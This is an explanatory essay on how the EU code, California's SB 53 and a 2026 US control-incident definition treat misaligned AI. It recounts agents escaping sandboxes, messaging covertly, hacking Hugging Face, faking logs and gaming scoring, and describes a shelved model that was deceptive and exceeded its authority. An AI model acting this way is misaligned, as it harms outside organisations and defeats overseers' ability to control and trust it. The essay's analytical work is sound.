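The charge that loose language lowers safety thresholds is convincing where a threshold already exists, as it does for weapons and power stations. It is harder to sustain for chatbots because, as Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say, nobody has agreed on acceptable levels of risk for AI, so there is no threshold to lower. Loose language can still make that absence harder to notice, which may be nearly as bad.

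They also call it speculative to ascribe autonomy to AI models. That position was easier to defend in 2025 than it is after the attack on Hugging Face. If safety engineering has no established method for agents that knowingly exceed their task, someone has to develop one, and that work will require some vocabulary. The people doing it could avoid much of the confusion by giving new tests new names and stating the threshold each test is meant to support.

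A strict definition can be abused too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a company could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring any research that didn't count as engineering. Researchers could test whether loose language has lowered standards by finding systems that buyers approved because of a new-style safety case and reassessing them under the older rules.

### Where the disagreements remain

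Clearer definitions would not settle several of the disagreements, but evidence could help with most of them. One is whether a model's goals add any danger once a system has good safeguards. Researchers could build a system with filters, limits and human checks, then run it with an ordinary model and again with an equally capable model trained to pursue a harmful goal. If both caused the same amount of harm despite the safeguards, Khlaaf's kind of assessment would be enough for that system. If the second model caused more, its goals should be counted as a hazard. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models became more capable.

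To help resolve the dispute over testing, a developer could measure how often a model breaks its instructions in tests, then have independent reviewers look for the same behaviour in records of ordinary use, with users' permission. Similar rates would support the engineers' confidence in testing. A much higher rate in ordinary use would suggest that the tests were missing some of this behaviour, perhaps because the model recognised that it was being tested.

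Dobbe and the alignment researchers also disagree about whether a model's good behaviour carries over to the systems built with it. Someone could test this by putting several models into several products and counting the harmful events. If the models with the best alignment scores did the least harm in every product, a hospital could reasonably use those scores when choosing a supplier. If the ranking of models by harm changed from product to product, the hospital would learn little from the scores without testing its own system.

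Any such study would need alignment scores that measure something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of how much people like a chatbot's answers. Scores on both correlated highly with the models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. A better score may therefore show only that a model has become more capable, which could also make it more dangerous. The scores may also measure something besides capability, so researchers should compare models of similar ability.

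Measurement can't settle whose values should count or how much harm is acceptable. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish between normative uncertainty, where a standard exists and an AI system could in principle learn it, and normative indeterminacy, where people haven't agreed on one. The companion chatbot is a case of indeterminacy. A large study could measure how many lonely users become depressed, but not how much flattery a company should be allowed to sell them. People would have to agree on that limit before an engineer could set a threshold or a trainer could choose the right reward.

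## Where do standards and laws now address a model's goals and behaviour?

Legislators and officials have begun to write rules about how models behave before researchers have settled these disagreements. China's Framework 2.0 covers loss of control. Three other texts name behaviour that alignment researchers study: a European code of practice from 2025, a California law in force since January 2026, and a definition that three US agencies published in October 2026.

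### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, because a failure in one of them could affect society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to fulfil these duties. The code is voluntary, but providers who don't follow it must show by other means that they comply with the Act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

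According to CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University, a provider that follows the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under the code, people have lost control of a model if they can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. This is narrower than the definition Li Qiang proposed in China. For example, a robot that tidies the wrong room is still under its owner's control under the European definition if she can send it to the right one.

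The code also lists sources of such risks, and separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The law firm BCLP gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability. Its examples of propensities are "misalignment with human intent", lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance.

The distinction matters because two models with the same abilities can need different safeguards. Suppose both can break into a company's network, but one does so only when a user asks, and the other sometimes does so to finish an ordinary task, such as writing a sales report. The provider could make the first model much safer by refusing requests from criminals. That wouldn't help with the second, because its users may not have asked for anything harmful.

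The code treats misalignment as a source of risk rather than a harm in itself, so a provider that finds a misaligned model still has to work out what damage it could do. Its list of risk sources also separates misalignment with intent from lawlessness. This is sensible, because a landlord's AI assistant that has a tenant's locks changed is doing what the landlord intends but breaking the law.

The code leaves open whose intent counts when the developer, the customer and the user want different things. As CSET explains, it also requires providers to repeat their assessments and safeguards until every risk they have identified is acceptable. However, there is no common figure for what counts as "acceptable".

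### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain in the framework how they use national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't prescribe a particular standard, according to a California Assembly analysis. A developer could write that it follows the NIST AI RMF on some points and its own methods on the rest.

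*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Legislators hoped to gather evidence about AI risks before committing to detailed rules that might soon be out of date.

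The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so the wording of a company's own framework can become a legal matter. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards described in OpenAI's framework. The framework called for these safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The accusation relied on OpenAI's own commitment, because legislators had written no rule about misalignment here. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

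Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Assembly's analysis gives four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
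- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

A catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York's and Illinois's laws define a critical safety incident in the same way.

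Only the clause on deception can apply when no harm has occurred. For it to apply, the deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". For example, a developer might have to report a model that was asked to repair the program that monitors it, but secretly disabled the program and said the repair had gone well. The developer wouldn't have to report the same behaviour if researchers had set up the situation to see whether the model would cheat.

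The exclusion has a practical reason. Researchers such as those at Apollo Research run many tests designed to elicit deception from models, and a state office could do little with a report on every one. But developers are most likely to discover deception in these tests, so the state could miss early signs of it.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of its models, usually every three months, according to the text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Arnold and Llerena, writing about reporting duties in general, warn that a company has a reason to carry out fewer assessments if it has to report only those it carries out and no law sets a minimum.

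### The 2026 definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions". These actions must also compromise the "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator has imposed to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The definition doesn't require deception, injury or a catastrophe. An event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, but didn't, is a near-miss.

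The word "implicit" brings this close to intent alignment. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy printer paper as cheaply as possible, and the agent opens a credit account in the company's name to get a discount. Nobody had thought to forbid this, but any employee would know that buying paper doesn't include taking on debt. The agencies' own examples include unauthorised financial transactions and moving machinery in unauthorised ways.

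The agencies distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is a computer system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. If a criminal plants a web page that tells the pharmacy's assistant to recommend double doses, and the assistant obeys, the agencies treat its answers as instructed. They also treat behaviour as instructed if it comes from a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model.

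TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. That seems right from the customer's side, because the wrong dose is equally dangerous whether the agent or an attacker chose it. But an investigator needs to know whether an agent exceeded its task by itself or obeyed a criminal, because the remedies differ. The agencies' definition separates those cases, and a company that suffers a prompt injection can still treat it as a cybersecurity incident. An alignment researcher might add that an agent that obeys instructions on any stranger's web page is itself faulty, even if a criminal exploited the fault.

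The same article objects to the document's intended audience. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and added that it may also apply to those who deploy them. According to the article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, though its own tally suggests the number is probably over 80. About half reached outside organisations, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. These victims also need advice, although it is reasonable to start with the developers, since they are best placed to prevent such incidents.

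These definitions are voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that they will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. For example, if an insurer offered cover for "control incidents" and copied the agencies' wording, the policy might not pay out after a prompt injection.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have, inside sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI also meant them to work separately. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer.

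Agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Some searched for the answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, where they gained control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR, about 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced it the next day.

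The agents gained nothing by it, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which got points. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they had read online about a stricter version of the scoring and carried on.

OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and attributed them to four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

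This account comes mostly from OpenAI, whose agents did the damage. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated independently, but only up to 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the intrusion into its own systems. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their findings are therefore more useful for judging what the agents did than what OpenAI did.

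### Whether the incident counts

| Text | Does the incident count? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2023 definition of safety | Probably, as a failure of safety | Whether "property" includes data and servers, and what the defined conditions were |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Very probably, as an intolerable risk | How much risk society would accept on behalf of outsiders |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Whether the agents' deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe |
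| The 2026 definition of a control incident | Yes | Whether the agents broke the operator's controls without instructions |

Nobody was physically hurt, so under NIST's 2023 definition the case depends on whether property was endangered. An intruder who controls a company's servers and reads its private files has endangered the company's property in any ordinary sense of the word.

OpenAI could still appeal to the defined conditions, but that would be a poor defence. It had intended a sandbox with no open route to the internet, and the sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about. On a literal reading, the conditions never held, so the incident doesn't show that the system was unsafe under them. But the agents left the sandbox by their own actions, and a system that can break out of its defined conditions is surely less safe than one that stays inside them.

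No standards committee has set a tolerable rate for internal tests that break into other companies, so an assessor applying Guide 51 would have to look for signs of what people accept. One sign is how the law treats similar acts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under US law (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Hugging Face had also not agreed to take part in the test.

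An assessor would then consider whether OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what it meant. By the time the tests resumed, people at OpenAI had seen the hazard, even if they hadn't assessed it, so OpenAI would find little support in Guide 51.

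The incident didn't involve death, injury or damage above $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena interpret the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking on set tasks.

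When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The remaining condition, that the incident show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

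State officials had already answered by 10 August, 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their full reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that day that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair point, but this incident was unusual.

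The timing illustrates a flaw that Arnold and Llerena find in the law. A developer cannot tell whether it must report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Often only an investigation can establish that, but the report was supposed to prompt the investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in dangerous fields or a failure of safety measures. They suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate to limit the burden.

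The incident is clearly a control incident under the agencies' 2026 definition, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions on their internet access and communication without anyone directing them to. The events of May, when agents first reached the internet, would probably have counted too, although the agents had not hacked any outsider. The agent that waited for "GO" complicates this slightly, because another agent did instruct it. If that second agent counted as an adversarial source, the first one's actions would be instructed. But the definition covers "one or more SI agents", so it seems better to judge the group as a whole, and no person had instructed the group to attack Hugging Face.

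The answers differ mainly because the texts have different purposes. Guide 51 and NIST's 2023 definition help someone judge a system by the danger it creates. California's legislators were deciding which events a company must report to the state, and they set a high threshold partly to satisfy the industry and the governor. The three agencies wanted to identify cases where an agent departs from its task so that developers can learn from them, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether anyone was harmed.

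Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, but according to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because its operator has told it the target is simulated may be following its instructions, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a control incident. Under Guide 51, however, the organisations they broke into faced much the same hazard as Hugging Face did.

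In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, though it had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. As quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Such a rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring proof of deception. It wouldn't cover an agent that deceived only its own developer, so the existing clause would still be needed.

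### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

None of these texts required OpenAI to withhold a misaligned model, but it did so in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September the company said it had dropped the plan because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

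In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Both faults resemble behaviour OpenAI had seen in July.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. These results might be connected, since an agent that never gives up has more reason to try things it shouldn't, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had kept working on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI hasn't shown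 that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

This is good evidence that alignment tests can influence a release. OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, although nobody had shown that the model would injure anyone. A safety engineer would normally want an estimate of harm before rejecting a product, but OpenAI acted on the model's tendencies alone. That seems defensible for a general-purpose agent, because OpenAI couldn't list everything customers would ask the agent to do.

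OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence about what other companies would do, or what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny. It followed the Hugging Face incident, an investigation by California's attorney general and the disclosure that another OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database. After those events, releasing an agent known to exceed its authority would have been hard to explain.

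Outsiders also can't check how far the model fell short. Jain said it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name the evaluations. Earlier that month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based on OpenAI's own alignment tests. In both cases, OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided which results were good enough.

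### How to measure misalignment, and how much to tolerate

A regulator would need an agreed measurement before it could set that threshold for every developer. The European code lists misalignment as something to assess but gives no common test for it. SB 53 has no measure of deception. The agencies don't say when an uninstructed action becomes "significant", and they leave severity scores for control incidents to future work.

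Part of the difficulty is that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the system around it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack infrastructure during its hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Customers would care most about the rate with that setup, but Hugging Face was harmed by a model running without it, so developers should probably publish a rate for each setting in which they use the model.

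Another problem is that tests of single agents could seriously underestimate what a group will do. In July, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined in an attack on an outside company, and OpenAI reports that the agents influenced one another's reasoning. Nobody knows what a test of agents working alone would have found, but if it had found that, say, 5% would attack, a developer might have expected only about 60 attackers.

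Even with a perfect measurement, someone would still have to decide what level is tolerable. That limit would have to depend on how many tasks the agents perform and how much damage each incident does. At a rate of one unauthorised intrusion in a million tasks, a developer's agents carrying out ten million tasks a day would cause ten intrusions a day.

The definition of a control incident at least lets developers count such incidents. If several companies recorded control incidents and near-misses in the same way, regulators could compare their rates and see whether they were falling. Regulators would also need to know how thoroughly each company had looked, because the company with the best monitoring might report the most incidents. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, but a count at the end of that month would have missed most of what was happening.

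In California, *Trust but Verify* recommends that the state get enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity to assess models. At the federal level, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, announces plans to update the agency's incident response guidelines. NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk, but has set no deadline. Because the guidelines cover what to do after an incident, even the finished version may not specify how often an agent may exceed its authority before a developer should stop using it.
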